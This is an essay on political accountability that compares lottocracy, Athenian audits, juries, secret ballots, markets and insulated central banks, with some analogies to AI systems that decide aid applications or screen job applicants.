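The philosopher Alexander Guerrero wants to replace elected legislatures with randomly chosen ones. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021), he imagines replacing the United States Congress with thirty national assemblies, each confined to one subject, such as agriculture, health or immigration. Each would have 300 members, drawn at random from all adult citizens to serve for three years. A third would be replaced each year, so the other two-thirds would always have some experience. Members would hear from experts, activists and stakeholders, consult the public, and draft and vote on laws. Service would be voluntary, but members might be paid around $500,000 a year, on condition that they avoided prohibited contact with interested parties and accepted monitoring afterwards.

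According to a review in Boston Review, Guerrero's 2024 book *Lottocracy* changes the numbers to twenty assemblies of 450, with 150 members replaced each year and pay starting at perhaps $100,000. Another review, also titled *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026), puts a citizen's lifetime chance of serving at roughly 12%. That figure presumably includes state and local assemblies, because the national ones would need only 3,000 new members a year.

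Guerrero argues that elections already fail to hold politicians to account, in reply to the objection that members of these assemblies would be less accountable because they could not be voted out. Voters can remove a representative, but to hold her meaningfully to account they must also know what she did, understand the issue, and be able to judge whether her conduct was good for them or for the country. Most voters know very little about any of this, and it would be irrational for them to spend much time learning it, since one vote almost never changes a result. Guerrero thinks this leaves representatives free to serve the rich and powerful. If representatives did follow public opinion closely, they would be relying on people who had not studied the question.

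In Bovens's terms, voters can impose consequences but are badly placed to question and judge politicians. Vandamme, in *Citizens' assemblies and accountability*, reports research by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels suggesting that voters reward and punish politicians for things they did not cause, including droughts and floods. Politicians who lose office for such reasons face a consequence but are hardly being held accountable. Vandamme nevertheless thinks that a defective check is better than none. Politicians who want another term try not to be caught breaking rules that nearly everyone accepts, and parties have reason to watch their own members. Guerrero has shown that elections provide less accountability than people suppose, but this does not show that a lottery would provide as much.

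Landa and Pevnick argue in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* that choosing legislators by lot would provide less protection against outside influence than electing them. Suppose a trade association becomes known for giving well-paid jobs to former legislators who voted its way. An elected politician who wants to keep her seat risks losing votes if she does too much for the association. A member chosen by lot will leave office however she behaves, so she has one chance to profit from her position and no electoral reason to hold back. Changing the length of the term would not solve the problem. Longer terms would give lobbyists more time to cultivate members, while shorter terms would make members depend on civil servants, who could delay any policy they disliked until the members left.

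Penalties might help, but Landa and Pevnick warn that penalties would also discourage people from serving. Those who still agreed would probably be bolder and more interested in politics than the average citizen, so the assembly would no longer resemble the public. Few people agree to serve even without penalties. Lever (2023), in *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise*, reports acceptance rates of just under 4% for the larger citizens' assemblies and 15% on average, and says the organisers of an event in Brussels needed about 50,000 phone calls to get some 700 people to attend.

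Guerrero's rules on contact and payment are meant to stop members from selling their votes. The Boston Review critic objects that the same rules could restrain elected politicians just as well, so they give no reason to prefer lotteries. That seems right as a comparison between the systems, but it also suggests that things other than re-election can keep an official honest. An American president in his second term cannot run again, but few people think this makes his power illegitimate, and courts and Congress can still hold him to account.

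According to Vandamme, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability based on sanctions, which suits agents nobody can safely trust, from accountability based on trust, which suits agents who already want to do the job well. A minister with great power and many temptations needs the threat of dismissal, while a researcher may need only to report on her work from time to time. Trust-based accountability, which is close to answerability, works best when someone can select trustworthy people. A lottery does not select for trustworthiness; at most, it avoids favouring people who want power badly enough to campaign for it. An assembly chosen by lot would have to rely on most ordinary people being conscientious once they are serving, which may be true of a weekend meeting but less true of three years in control of energy policy.

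Hélène Landemore, another political theorist, is less troubled by the objection. Boston Review's *The Case for Abolishing Elections* describes her 2020 book *Open Democracy* as a case for government by large, randomly selected "mini-publics". According to Vandamme, she regards accountability as a matter of good governance rather than part of what makes a regime democratic. On this view, legitimacy could still require accountability, because a regime might need more than democracy to be legitimate. But if being democratic is enough for legitimacy, her view implies that accountability is optional.

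Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, objects to giving such assemblies the final say, and her objection would stand even if members faced severe penalties. She thinks the arrangement requires the public to defer blindly, meaning that a citizen has no reason to expect the assembly to decide as she would have if she had considered the question with the relevant information. Lafont compares this to choosing a candidate by tossing a coin. Someone who knows nothing about water treatment can still sensibly defer to a representative who shares her values, so the citizen's ignorance of the subject is not the problem. Nor does it help that citizens agreed to the arrangement and can end it, she argues, because people could authorise a dictator on the same terms and would not be governing themselves. Her complaint is about control, as Pettit's was in the case of the kindly master.

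Defenders of sortition can reply that a random sample resembles the population, so the conclusions of its majority are evidence of what most citizens would conclude after similar study. That gives most citizens some reason to expect agreement, but it gives very little to a member of a small minority. Lafont holds that deferring to a majority is blind in any case, whether it is a majority of the sample or of the whole electorate. Yet she concedes a point to Robert Goodin, who imagines a citizen convinced by a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gets her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen would not be deferring blindly. So the force of her objection depends on what a citizen has reason to believe about the assembly, and some citizens might have good reason to trust it. (Slater takes up the case for single-issue legislatures in connection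 with AI in Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*.)

### How Athens audited officials chosen by lot

Ancient Athens filled most of its offices by lot and held the officeholders to account. It drew lots with a kleroterion, a stone slab with slots for citizens' name tickets and a tube that released black and white balls, so in a modest sense a machine chose who would govern. Aristotle says that Athenians filled routine administrative posts by lot, except for a few, such as military treasurer, which they filled by election.

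*The Athenian Procedure(s) of dokimasia* describes the examination that officials had to pass before they took up their posts. Examiners asked a future archon, one of the chief magistrates, about his parents, family tombs, taxes and military service, but the examination did not test skill. When his term ended, he had to submit his accounts to ten auditors, also chosen by lot. If they found that he had embezzled money, they brought him before a court, and Aristotle reports that a convicted embezzler had to repay ten times the sum. *Dangerous Counsel* stresses that officials faced such procedures before, during and after their service, whether elected or chosen by lot.

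This is enough to refute the claim that sortition cannot be combined with accountability, since how someone gets an office doesn't determine what she must answer for afterwards. It is weaker evidence that a legislature like Guerrero's could be held accountable, because an auditor can discover that money is missing but would find it much harder to establish that a vote on water quality was wrong. The Athenians also limited what these officials could do. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, emphasise that the assembly open to all citizens broadly set the agenda, while bodies chosen by lot mostly prepared, checked or carried out its decisions. Members of the Council of Five Hundred served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice. About a third of citizens, a group limited to adult men and excluding slaves and resident foreigners, served on it at some point.

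In Athens, jurors gave the final judgment on an official's accounts, and nobody audited the jurors. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps* (422 BC), an old juror boasts that jurors never have to account for what they do. A forum that can punish an official has power over him, so if all such power requires accountability, the forum needs another forum to judge it, and so on, until the chain either runs in a circle or ends with someone who answers to nobody. Athens ended the chain with panels of 501 to 1,501 jurors, who were assigned to their courtrooms by lot and sat for a single day.

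### Juries

Modern jurors are almost as free. In 1670 an English court fined and imprisoned the jurors who had refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment and won, and since then English judges have not punished jurors for their verdicts. English jurors usually give no reasons, and it is a crime for them to reveal their deliberations. A jury can send someone to prison for life while meeting almost no element of Bovens's definition of accountability.

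In *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights examined how far jury verdicts without reasons are compatible with a fair trial. A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of helping to organise the murder of the politician André Cools, and he was sentenced to 20 years. The jurors answered yes to four questions about his guilt and gave no reasons. Taxquet complained that he could not tell why they had convicted him.

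The court allowed jurors to give no reasons as long as the trial had enough safeguards to prevent arbitrariness and to let the accused understand his conviction. A discussion of the judgment on the legal database Lexploria gives as examples the judge's directions to the jury and precise questions that form a framework for the verdict. The four questions in Taxquet's case did not show which evidence had persuaded the jurors, so the court found a breach. According to the Law Gazette, it ordered Belgium to pay him €4,000. The British government had supported Belgium, arguing that its own juries need not give reasons because they reach their verdicts after a detailed summing-up by the judge. The legal scholar Paul Roberts, in an article summarised on the ECHR Blog, reads the judgment as confirming that the unreasoned verdicts of traditional common-law juries are acceptable in principle.

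After an earlier ruling in Taxquet's favour, Belgium had already begun in December 2009 to require reasons for guilty verdicts, which jurors write with the help of professional judges (Hemptinne 2011). Judge Sverre Erik Jebens, in an opinion reproduced by Lexploria, doubted that such reasons could truly reflect the jurors' thinking if the judges helping to write them had not taken part in the deliberations. The same doubt would apply to explanations that a ministry wrote for its AI system's refusals after the system had made them.

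Belgium had to answer in Strasbourg and pay the damages, and none of the jurors did. The State Department similarly answered for the visa lottery, but the jurors, unlike the draw, made a judgement about Taxquet and could have made it badly. People accept that jurors don't answer for their verdicts partly because accountable jurors might be worse. A juror who had to defend her verdict to the defendant's friends, or to a government that wanted a conviction, would have reason to decide as they wished. Owen and Smith note that jury tampering is illegal, and jurors can be isolated during a trial, because outsiders have an interest in putting pressure on them.

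The jury's task is also narrow. Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that random selection works best for narrow tasks in which citizens judge rival claims by definite standards. Citizens need little training for these tasks, so organisers have few chances to manipulate them. Legislators must weigh many issues against each other, and Bagg thinks ordinary citizens would need years of preparation to do this, during which they would become open to the same influences as career politicians. He therefore opposes legislatures chosen by lot and proposes juries that oversee officials at points where wealthy interests might capture a decision. If he is right, the legitimacy of juries is poor evidence that an unaccountable body can legitimately hold broad powers.

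### Secret ballots

Voters also exercise power over other people and answer to nobody for it. John Stuart Mill objected to this in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that a vote is a trust, because it gives the voter power over others, and that she must use it for the public good. He concluded that people should normally vote "under the eye and criticism of the public". He feared that a secret ballot would teach them that the vote was theirs to use for their own interest or out of spite. He accepted secrecy where the powerful could coerce voters, but thought this danger had greatly declined in Britain.

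The next few years gave little support to his optimism. After the 1868 election, landlords in west Wales evicted tenants who had voted Liberal, and Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872. Open voting had made the tenants accountable in a sense, but to landlords who had no right to judge them. As with the World Bank, it matters a great deal who the forum is, and in this case having no forum was better than having the landlords as the forum.

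Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived Mill's case in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). One vote so rarely changes a result that voters lose almost nothing by voting carelessly or out of prejudice. If others could see how they voted, Brennan and Pettit argue, people would want to be able to defend their choices and would vote more responsibly. They grant that bribery and intimidation count against open voting, but think many modern societies could avoid both. This seems too hopeful, because an employer or a spouse can intimidate one person without controlling many votes, and social media has made it much easier to punish people for unpopular opinions. But their argument does show that societies with secret ballots have deliberately given up holding voters to account in order to protect their independence.

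People accept that exchange when voters choose a government or decide a general question, but less readily when they decide about a named individual. In March 2000, voters in the Swiss town of Emmen voted on whether to grant citizenship to 56 foreign residents. They accepted eight, all of them Italian, and rejected the rest, most of whom came from the former Yugoslavia. Nobody doubted that the voters had been authorised to decide or that their votes had been counted correctly. But in 2003 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled against naturalisation by popular ballot, because an applicant has a right to know why she was refused, and thousands of people voting in secret cannot tell her. An applicant for aid is in much the same position, so the ordinary secret ballot does little to justify an AI system that refuses her without giving reasons.

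### What takes the place of accountability

Juries and voters show that people can hold serious power legitimately without individually answering for it. But the power has to be limited in other ways, such as by a narrow remit. A jury decides whether a defendant is guilty of a particular charge, on evidence that a judge has allowed, and a higher court may be able to overturn a conviction. An AI system can have a narrow remit too. A ministry could restrict its system to comparing incomes with the legal limit, which would be a tighter restriction than most human officials work under.

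Rotation is harder to reproduce with AI systems. A prejudiced jury may ruin one trial, but the next defendant faces a different jury. An AI system that misclassifies loans from relatives as income will make the same mistake for every applicant with such loans until somebody corrects it. The ministry could replace the system every year, or assign applications at random among several systems, but this would help only if the systems made different errors, and systems trained on the same past decisions may well make the same ones.

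Each voter also has very little power, and a juror can seldom decide a case alone. According to Lever, juries in England and Wales had to be unanimous to convict until 1967, and judges may now accept a majority of ten out of twelve if the jurors cannot all agree. Bribing or deceiving one person therefore achieves little. Using a single system to decide every application concentrates power in that system and in the person who sets its threshold. Requiring several independent systems to agree before anyone is refused would spread the power more widely, provided different people controlled them.

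An AI system cannot share the circumstances of the people it decides about. Jurors might one day stand trial themselves, and members of Guerrero's assemblies would go home after three years to live under the laws they had passed. This gives them a reason for care that does not depend on sanctions, though not a very reliable one, since a wealthy juror may never expect to be accused of burglary. An AI system that decides aid applications will never need aid, but neither will many of the officials it would replace. These officials also tend to stay in their jobs for years and decide thousands of cases, often alone. Governments have relied on appeals, audits and superiors who can dismiss them to restrain such officials, rather than on rotation or shared circumstances. In this respect, the AI system is much more like a career official than a juror.

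## Markets, where no one decides the result

Jurors and voters at least make a decision, even if they never have to defend it. In a market, nobody decides how much a roofer earns compared with a translator, or which of two bakeries on the same street will fail. Such results depend on what thousands of people buy, sell and charge, and they can change a life as much as a court ruling can. If power over others is legitimate only when someone is accountable for how it is used, then either markets are illegitimate or nobody is exercising power when a baker is ruined by competition. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument that such results are nobody's doing.

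### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, denied that the way a market distributes income can be unjust. The argument comes from the second volume, which first appeared in 1976, and runs roughly like this:

1. Only human conduct is just or unjust. A state of affairs can be unjust only if someone is responsible for it.
2. In a market, nobody intends or foresees how much each person will end up with.
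3. So nobody is responsible for the distribution, and it is neither just nor unjust.

Hayek compared complaints about market incomes to complaints about illness. People who say it is unfair that one family has had so much bad luck cannot name anybody who treated the family unjustly. He accepted that people can behave unjustly in a market, for instance by cheating, but he thought calling market incomes unjust made no more sense than calling the score of a fair game unjust. He admitted that many of these incomes would be very unjust if someone had deliberately allocated them.

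Hayek also explained why people should put up with such a process. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and prices let each of them respond to what the others know. When a wage falls, people have reason to look for other work, so some must suffer disappointments they did nothing to deserve. Someone who demands protection from this would deny others the chances that gave her the position she wants to keep. He thought markets had brought about the greatest reduction in arbitrary power in history, because nobody could fix other people's incomes any longer.

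He was writing about justice, but the argument also applies to legitimacy. If nobody exercises power when a bakery fails, nobody needs to be entitled to that power or accountable for it.

### What people can foresee, and what they choose

Lister (2011), in *The 'Mirage' of Social Justice*, finds a gap in Hayek's reasoning. Hayek first says that a state of affairs can be unjust if someone is responsible for bringing it about or for allowing it. Two pages later, he says that only situations created by human will can be unjust. His conclusion depends on leaving out responsibility for allowing a situation. If the government had a duty to relieve a family's poverty and did nothing, the poverty could be unjust even though nobody had meant to cause it.

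Raymond Plant, a political philosopher whose work is discussed in Griffiths's *Responses to the new right*, objects to Hayek's focus on intention. Anyone can predict that certain groups will end up with less in a market, even if nobody can predict exactly who will lose. Plant thinks people are responsible for the foreseeable results of their actions as well as the intended ones. Otherwise, they could escape responsibility by describing their intentions ever more narrowly. He also imagines finding a frail old man whom a gust of wind has knocked face down into a flooded gutter. Plant thinks walking past him would be an injustice, even though nobody pushed him.

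Plant saw that this could make people responsible for almost everything. In a newspaper article, he wondered whether he was to blame for every harm he could have prevented, and whether he would have fewer duties if he stopped watching the news. This is a real difficulty for individuals, but it is less serious for a legislature, which considers a limited number of laws and can employ people to work out the laws' effects.

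Another objection concerns those laws. Legislators and judges choose the rules that a market depends on, such as those about property, contracts and bankruptcy, and the state enforces them. John Rawls called a society's main institutions, taken together, its basic structure. Hodgson (2025), in *Patterns, Prices, and Powers*, explains that Rawls made this structure the primary subject of justice because people cannot choose whether to live under it and it deeply shapes what they can become. Lister adds that several sets of rules would preserve people's basic liberties and the advantages of markets, but some would leave the poorest better off than other sets would. People choose between these sets together, and they can do so justly or unjustly.

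Hayek largely conceded this. He wrote that the deliberate design of political institutions raises a genuine problem of justice, and he quoted Rawls with approval. Even Haeffele and Storr, who work in a research programme named after Hayek, say that a thorough critique of social justice must deal with rules that predictably favour some groups. Hayek's argument is therefore much narrower than it first seems, since it may explain why nobody has to answer for one baker's failure, but legislators still have to answer for the bankruptcy law.

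Iris Marion Young extends responsibility beyond legislators. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes a single mother who is about to become homeless although no landlord, employer or official has wronged her. Young blames none of them, but argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain the housing market shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, and that people with more influence have more of it. *Hayek's Appreciative Theory and Social Justice* (Cowen, 2020) reports a similar reply to Hayek from the philosopher Adam Swift, that sharing a responsibility does not remove it. That is true, but no parliament or court can call several million tenants, landlords and homebuyers to explain themselves. Young's view is more useful for working out who should act than who should be accountable.

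### A permit market and a closed plant

Suppose a legislature caps industrial emissions and sells permits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide. A cement plant emits 400,000 tonnes and earns €12 million a year before paying for permits, so it makes money as long as a permit costs less than €30. During a cold winter, power stations burn more coal and buy more permits. The permit price rises from €25 to €40, the plant starts losing €4 million a year, and it closes.

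The plant's owner signed the closure papers, but could have kept the plant open only at a loss. The legislators had never discussed this plant, and the power companies did not know they were affecting it. On Hayek's view, the workers have suffered a misfortune rather than an injustice. This label has political consequences, according to a lecture at Gresham College, because many people think the state has a duty to correct injustices but not to make up for bad luck.

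The workers can still ask legislators why they set the cap where they did, since a tighter cap means fewer permits and higher prices. They can also ask about exemptions. If the legislature let fertiliser factories emit without permits but kept the same national target, it had to tighten the cap for everyone else, which raised the price.

The workers can ask about the allocation too, although a different one might not have saved their jobs. Suppose the plant had received 400,000 permits for free. At €40 each, they would be worth €16 million, more than the plant could earn by using them. If the law let the owner keep the permits after closing the plant, the owner would make more money by closing it and selling them. The free permits would have protected the owner but not the workers, and the legislators could have foreseen this.

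*The Mantle of Justice* uses the term "planned spontaneity" for the objection that people can intentionally create and modify spontaneous orders, so these orders are open to complaints of injustice. A permit market is an especially clear case because a statute creates it. In the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, governments issued more permits than companies needed, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. Governments had decided how many permits to issue, although no trader had chosen the price.

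A parliamentary committee could question a minister about all of this, and voters could remove her. But nobody could tell the workers why the price reached €40 when €29 would have kept the plant open. As in a well-run lottery, people are accountable for how the institution works but not for each result. No one necessarily deserves blame either, since the cap may have been right even though people lost their jobs because of it.

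### Markets as a form of governance

The philosopher Waheed Hussain thought that markets exercise a kind of power even when no individual controls the result. In *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), published posthumously, he argues that prices and wages continually change people's options, drawing them into an efficient pattern of work and consumption whatever they think of it. Franklin-Hall's *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (2025) discusses his comparison with mice in a maze, where a scientist opens and closes doors so that the mice keep meeting, although each mouse always has more than one way to go. Hussain thinks there is still control in a market without a scientist, dispersed among everyone whose choices affect prices. Even the head of an oil company is subject to it, since she will probably lose her job or lose business to a competitor if she refuses to expand drilling for moral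 reasons.

Hussain calls this "governance without government", and thinks it needs the same kind of justification as a government. He would keep markets, because he accepts Hayek's view that nothing else coordinates production so efficiently. But he says that a market economy must also respond to other values, such as fairness and the environment, and that people must be able to see how it is justified and have good reason to trust it. At present, a car worker who sees factory jobs disappearing cannot tell from prices whether people want fewer cars or foreign manufacturers are taking advantage of weak labour laws.

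Franklin-Hall doubts that people in markets are much like the mice. The scientist's aim has nothing to do with what the mice want, whereas an efficient market satisfies its participants' preferences as far as possible. Hodgson points out that every large institution bypasses individual judgement, because no society could give each person a veto. He would put more weight on the powers that markets give to particular people. A poet who cannot earn a living because nobody likes poetry has little to complain about, but if the reason is that one rich man dislikes poetry and only his preferences count, her life depends on him in an objectionable way.

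Hodgson's version is more persuasive, and it is easier to connect with accountability because it identifies people whose power someone could check. It also suggests that the case for holding no one accountable for a result weakens as the result depends on fewer people.

### Consent and exit

Defenders of markets often say that people do not need accountability if they can refuse a deal or take their business elsewhere. A customer who buys a loaf has agreed to the price, so the baker owes her no hearing about it. But this consent covers only the people who made the deal. The cement workers never agreed to the power companies' purchases of permits. Consent to an exchange also says little about the rules that determined what each side had to offer, and nobody accepts the whole of patent law by buying a pair of shoes. It means even less when refusing would leave someone with nowhere to live.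 (Whether people consent to the state that makes the rules is a separate question.)

People's ability to leave can partly substitute for accountability to a forum. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation (exit) from complaining to it (voice). A baker who sells stale bread loses customers and has to improve or close. This works only if the customers have somewhere better to go and the baker suffers when they leave. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though its customers could switch to lorries. Public money protected it from the loss of revenue, and the customers who left were the ones most likely to have complained.

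Hirschman also saw that exit can fail when there are many competitors. If they all have the same fault, each firm loses dissatisfied customers but gains those of its rivals. The customers keep moving instead of complaining, and no firm has much reason to change.

### When many employers use one model

An AI system that scores people resembles a market in that nobody chooses the individual results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) studies pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database by how they played. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the others without considering them further. No engineer decided to turn down a particular applicant, but the employer chose which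 employees applicants should resemble, and pymetrics chose the games and the method.

Hayek thought that distributive justice had no meaning in a market, but did have meaning inside an organisation that someone directs. A ministry that uses an AI system to decide applications for aid is such an organisation, so someone could accept Hayek's whole argument and still call the system's refusals unjust. His defence of prices does not help the ministry either, because prices combine the judgements of millions of people, whereas the system applies one model to everybody. The ministry could also change the system's threshold at will, which nobody can do to a market price.

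An applicant rejected by one private employer can apply to others, but this is less reassuring if they use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average, so as a rough guide, four independent decisions would have shut out about 3%. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, also more than chance would predict. By contrast, the researchers found that rejections were consistent with independent decisions in an earlier experiment, which had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies.

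Applicants could take the pymetrics tests only once every 330 days, so they carried the same results from one employer to the next. Some employers also shared a model, as 42 models served more than one company. The researchers simulated how 939 applicants would have done with 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but nobody applies for hundreds of jobs. When the simulation included only jobs that applicants might more plausibly have considered, people needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Rejected applicants could still go elsewhere, but it took more effort, and a recommendation only got them as far as a human recruiter.

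*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. If a hundred people compete for ninety jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A shared algorithm changes which ten, but a candidate who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, once the winner has taken a job. The paper also suggests that discrimination may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in many. The pymetrics study supports this, because researchers used the vendor's records to find racial disparities in individual positions that did not appear in the overall figures.

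Their point about numbers is good, but it depends on a fixed number of places. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan does not have to lend the money to someone else, and an aid office should pay everyone who qualifies, so an error that every decision-maker shares can leave more people without loans or aid.

Shared errors also weaken the pressure that applicants put on employers by going elsewhere. If every employer wrongly rejects the same good applicant, none of them loses her to a competitor, so none has much reason to notice the mistake. An employer might gain by considering applicants the others overlook. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms that all interview the top scorers gain less from their interviews because they are pursuing the same people. But an employer that looks further down the list still needs some other way to recognise the good applicants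 there.

Employers can come to rely on one algorithm through the market, without anyone choosing that result. Hedden and Raghavan describe an earlier model in which each of two firms does better by using a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet together they may hire worse people than if each had used its own. As with the permit market, legislators can still answer for the rules that allow this reliance. Hedden and Raghavan mention a proposal to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending across a whole sector. Another response is to hold the maker of the shared score accountable, which is close to what the European court did when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as itself a decision.

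An applicant for aid cannot go elsewhere even if every ministry uses a different model, because only one ministry can pay her. If she gives up, that puts no pressure on the ministry, because unlike a bakery losing a customer, it saves money when an applicant leaves.

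## Agencies insulated from elected politicians

Insulated agencies are public bodies whose heads elected politicians cannot dismiss or instruct at will. Central banks are the best known, but many countries also insulate the regulators of competition, energy and broadcasting. If a central bank's policy raises the rate on a homeowner's €200,000 loan from 2% to 5%, she pays about €6,000 more a year in interest. A committee voted for that policy, whereas nobody chooses a market price. She cannot switch to a different central bank, and in most rich countries the politicians she elects could not have stopped the committee. The heads of insulated agencies hold wide powers for years at a time, so they are a harder test of the demand for accountability than jurors are.

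### Why legislatures give up control

The main argument for insulating a central bank is that politicians cannot credibly promise to keep inflation low. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon modelled it for inflation in 1983. Workers and employers agree wages in advance, so they must guess how fast prices will rise. If they expect no inflation and prices then rise by 4%, labour becomes cheaper than employers planned, so they hire more people. A government would like those extra jobs, especially before an election.

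A simplified version of Barro and Gordon's model shows why this fails. Suppose the government gains four points for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and loses half the square of the inflation rate because inflation does harm:

score = 4 × (actual inflation − expected inflation) − ½ × (actual inflation)²

| People expect | The government delivers | Score |
|---|---|---|
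| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | +8 |
| 4% | 4% | −8 |
| 4% | 0% | −16 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government scores highest with 4%. Wage bargainers can work this out, so they expect 4%. The country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs, and the government scores −8 when it could have scored 0 with zero inflation. Promising zero inflation does not help, because if people believed the promise, the government could score 8 by breaking it. Once people expect 4%, even a government that wants stable prices cannot deliver them without making labour unexpectedly expensive and putting people out of work.

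The government lacks a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others have reason to believe because its maker would not gain by breaking it. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker is useful because she will sometimes refuse what most voters want at the time so that they can have what they want over several years.

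Some evidence suggests that insulation works. In March 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed the governor of Turkey's central bank two days after it raised its main rate to 19%. The bank later cut rates, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022, compared with under 11% in the euro area. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. But this is only a correlation, and countries whose citizens hate inflation may be more likely to insulate their central banks. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, also doubted the model's assumption that central bankers are tempted to create surprise inflation. He wrote that he had never seen this temptation among his colleagues.

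Promises cause a similar problem in regulation. A government that wants a company to build power lines may promise to let it charge fair prices, but once the lines are built, the government can win votes by forcing those prices down. The company is more likely to invest if an insulated regulator sets the prices. Insulation also helps officials stay impartial. An official deciding whether two companies may merge should not have to worry about which of them gave money to the president's campaign.

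### Dismissal, instruction and the courts

Protection from dismissal does not imply protection from instructions, and neither implies protection from judges. Three central banks show how much the combinations vary.

| Central bank | Can politicians dismiss its heads at will? | Can politicians instruct it? | Do courts review its monetary policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | No | The government sets the inflation target and can give directions in an emergency | They could in principle |
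| European Central Bank | No | No, a treaty forbids it | Yes |
| Federal Reserve | No | No, but Congress can change its goals by law | Hardly ever |

The Bank of England's committee chooses how to reach its inflation target, but not the target itself. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter to the finance minister. A 1989 law in New Zealand went further and let the government dismiss the central bank's governor for missing the agreed target. The European Central Bank has more protection from politicians, but the European Court of Justice has examined its bond-buying programmes. American judges have mostly left the Federal Reserve's interest rates alone, and in 1929 an appeals court in New York said that correcting them by judicial decree seemed "almost grotesque".

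Even the Federal Reserve meets most of Bovens's definition of accountability. Its chair testifies to Congress twice a year, and Congress can pass judgement and rewrite the law. In 1981, under Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve pushed interest rates close to 20% to end years of inflation. Unemployment reached 10.8% the next year, indebted farmers surrounded its headquarters with tractors, and a congressman tried to have Volcker impeached. Congress questioned him repeatedly but did not change his powers, and President Reagan reappointed him in 1983. Volcker had to answer to a forum that could have acted against him, but voters could not remove him or elect someone who readily could. Most insulated agencies likewise lack electoral accountability.

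The legal scholar Marijn van der Sluis doubts that accountability is the right test for the European Central Bank. This doubt is reasonable, because the more easily a parliament can punish the bank for its interest rates, the less credible the bank's promise about inflation becomes. The European Parliament can question the bank's president but cannot dismiss her, and changing the bank's main goal requires a treaty change that every member state accepts. The Parliament's hearings therefore provide little more than answerability. One could ask instead whether the member states properly authorised the bank to pursue this goal and whether it has kept to it, which a court can check. Defending the bank this way relies on a procedural account of legitimacy and concedes that some serious powers can be legitimate without accountability in Bovens's full sense.

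### Tucker's criteria

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for insulating an agency in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). In an essay on the book, The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he rejects the common defence that these agencies are expert. Experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. He thinks the best reason for insulation is the need for credible commitment. But politicians have trouble keeping promises in every area of government, so this reason alone could justify delegating almost everything. Blinder once suggested moving part of tax policy to an independent agency on much the same grounds. Tucker would let a legislature insulate an agency only if several conditions hold together:

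1. *The goal is settled.* The legislature must state it clearly enough for the public to see whether the agency is meeting it. An inflation target of 2% passes, and a duty to regulate "in the public interest" does not.
2. *Public preferences are stable.* Hardly anyone campaigns for high and volatile inflation. Americans are so divided over environmental policy that Tucker doubts it could qualify.
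3. *Politicians need help to commit.* If a government has no temptation to abandon the goal, ministers can pursue it themselves.
4. *The instruments work.* Experts outside the agency should be confident that its tools will have the intended effect. Otherwise, delegation is an experiment that voters cannot stop.
5. *The agency makes no major choices about values or distribution.* Elected politicians should decide who gains and who loses.

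Under these conditions, an agency can be trustworthy without the threat of an election. Its officials want the respect of their profession and the public, and when their goal is clear, they earn that respect by doing what the legislature asked. These conditions also limit what a central bank should do. Tucker thinks it should not steer credit towards favoured industries, and that its supervision of banks needs clearer objectives.

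Central banks have the most trouble with the last condition. After the 2008 financial crisis, several of them created money to buy bonds, which raised the prices of bonds, shares and houses. The Bank of England reported in 2012 that the richest 5% of British households held 40% of the financial assets that people owned outside pension funds. It added that most people would have been worse off without the purchases, because the recession would have been deeper. The philosopher Peter Dietsch argues in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2020) that central banks cannot avoid affecting distribution. Jens van 't Klooster also rejects the view that monetary policy is a narrow technical task that raises no political questions, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020).

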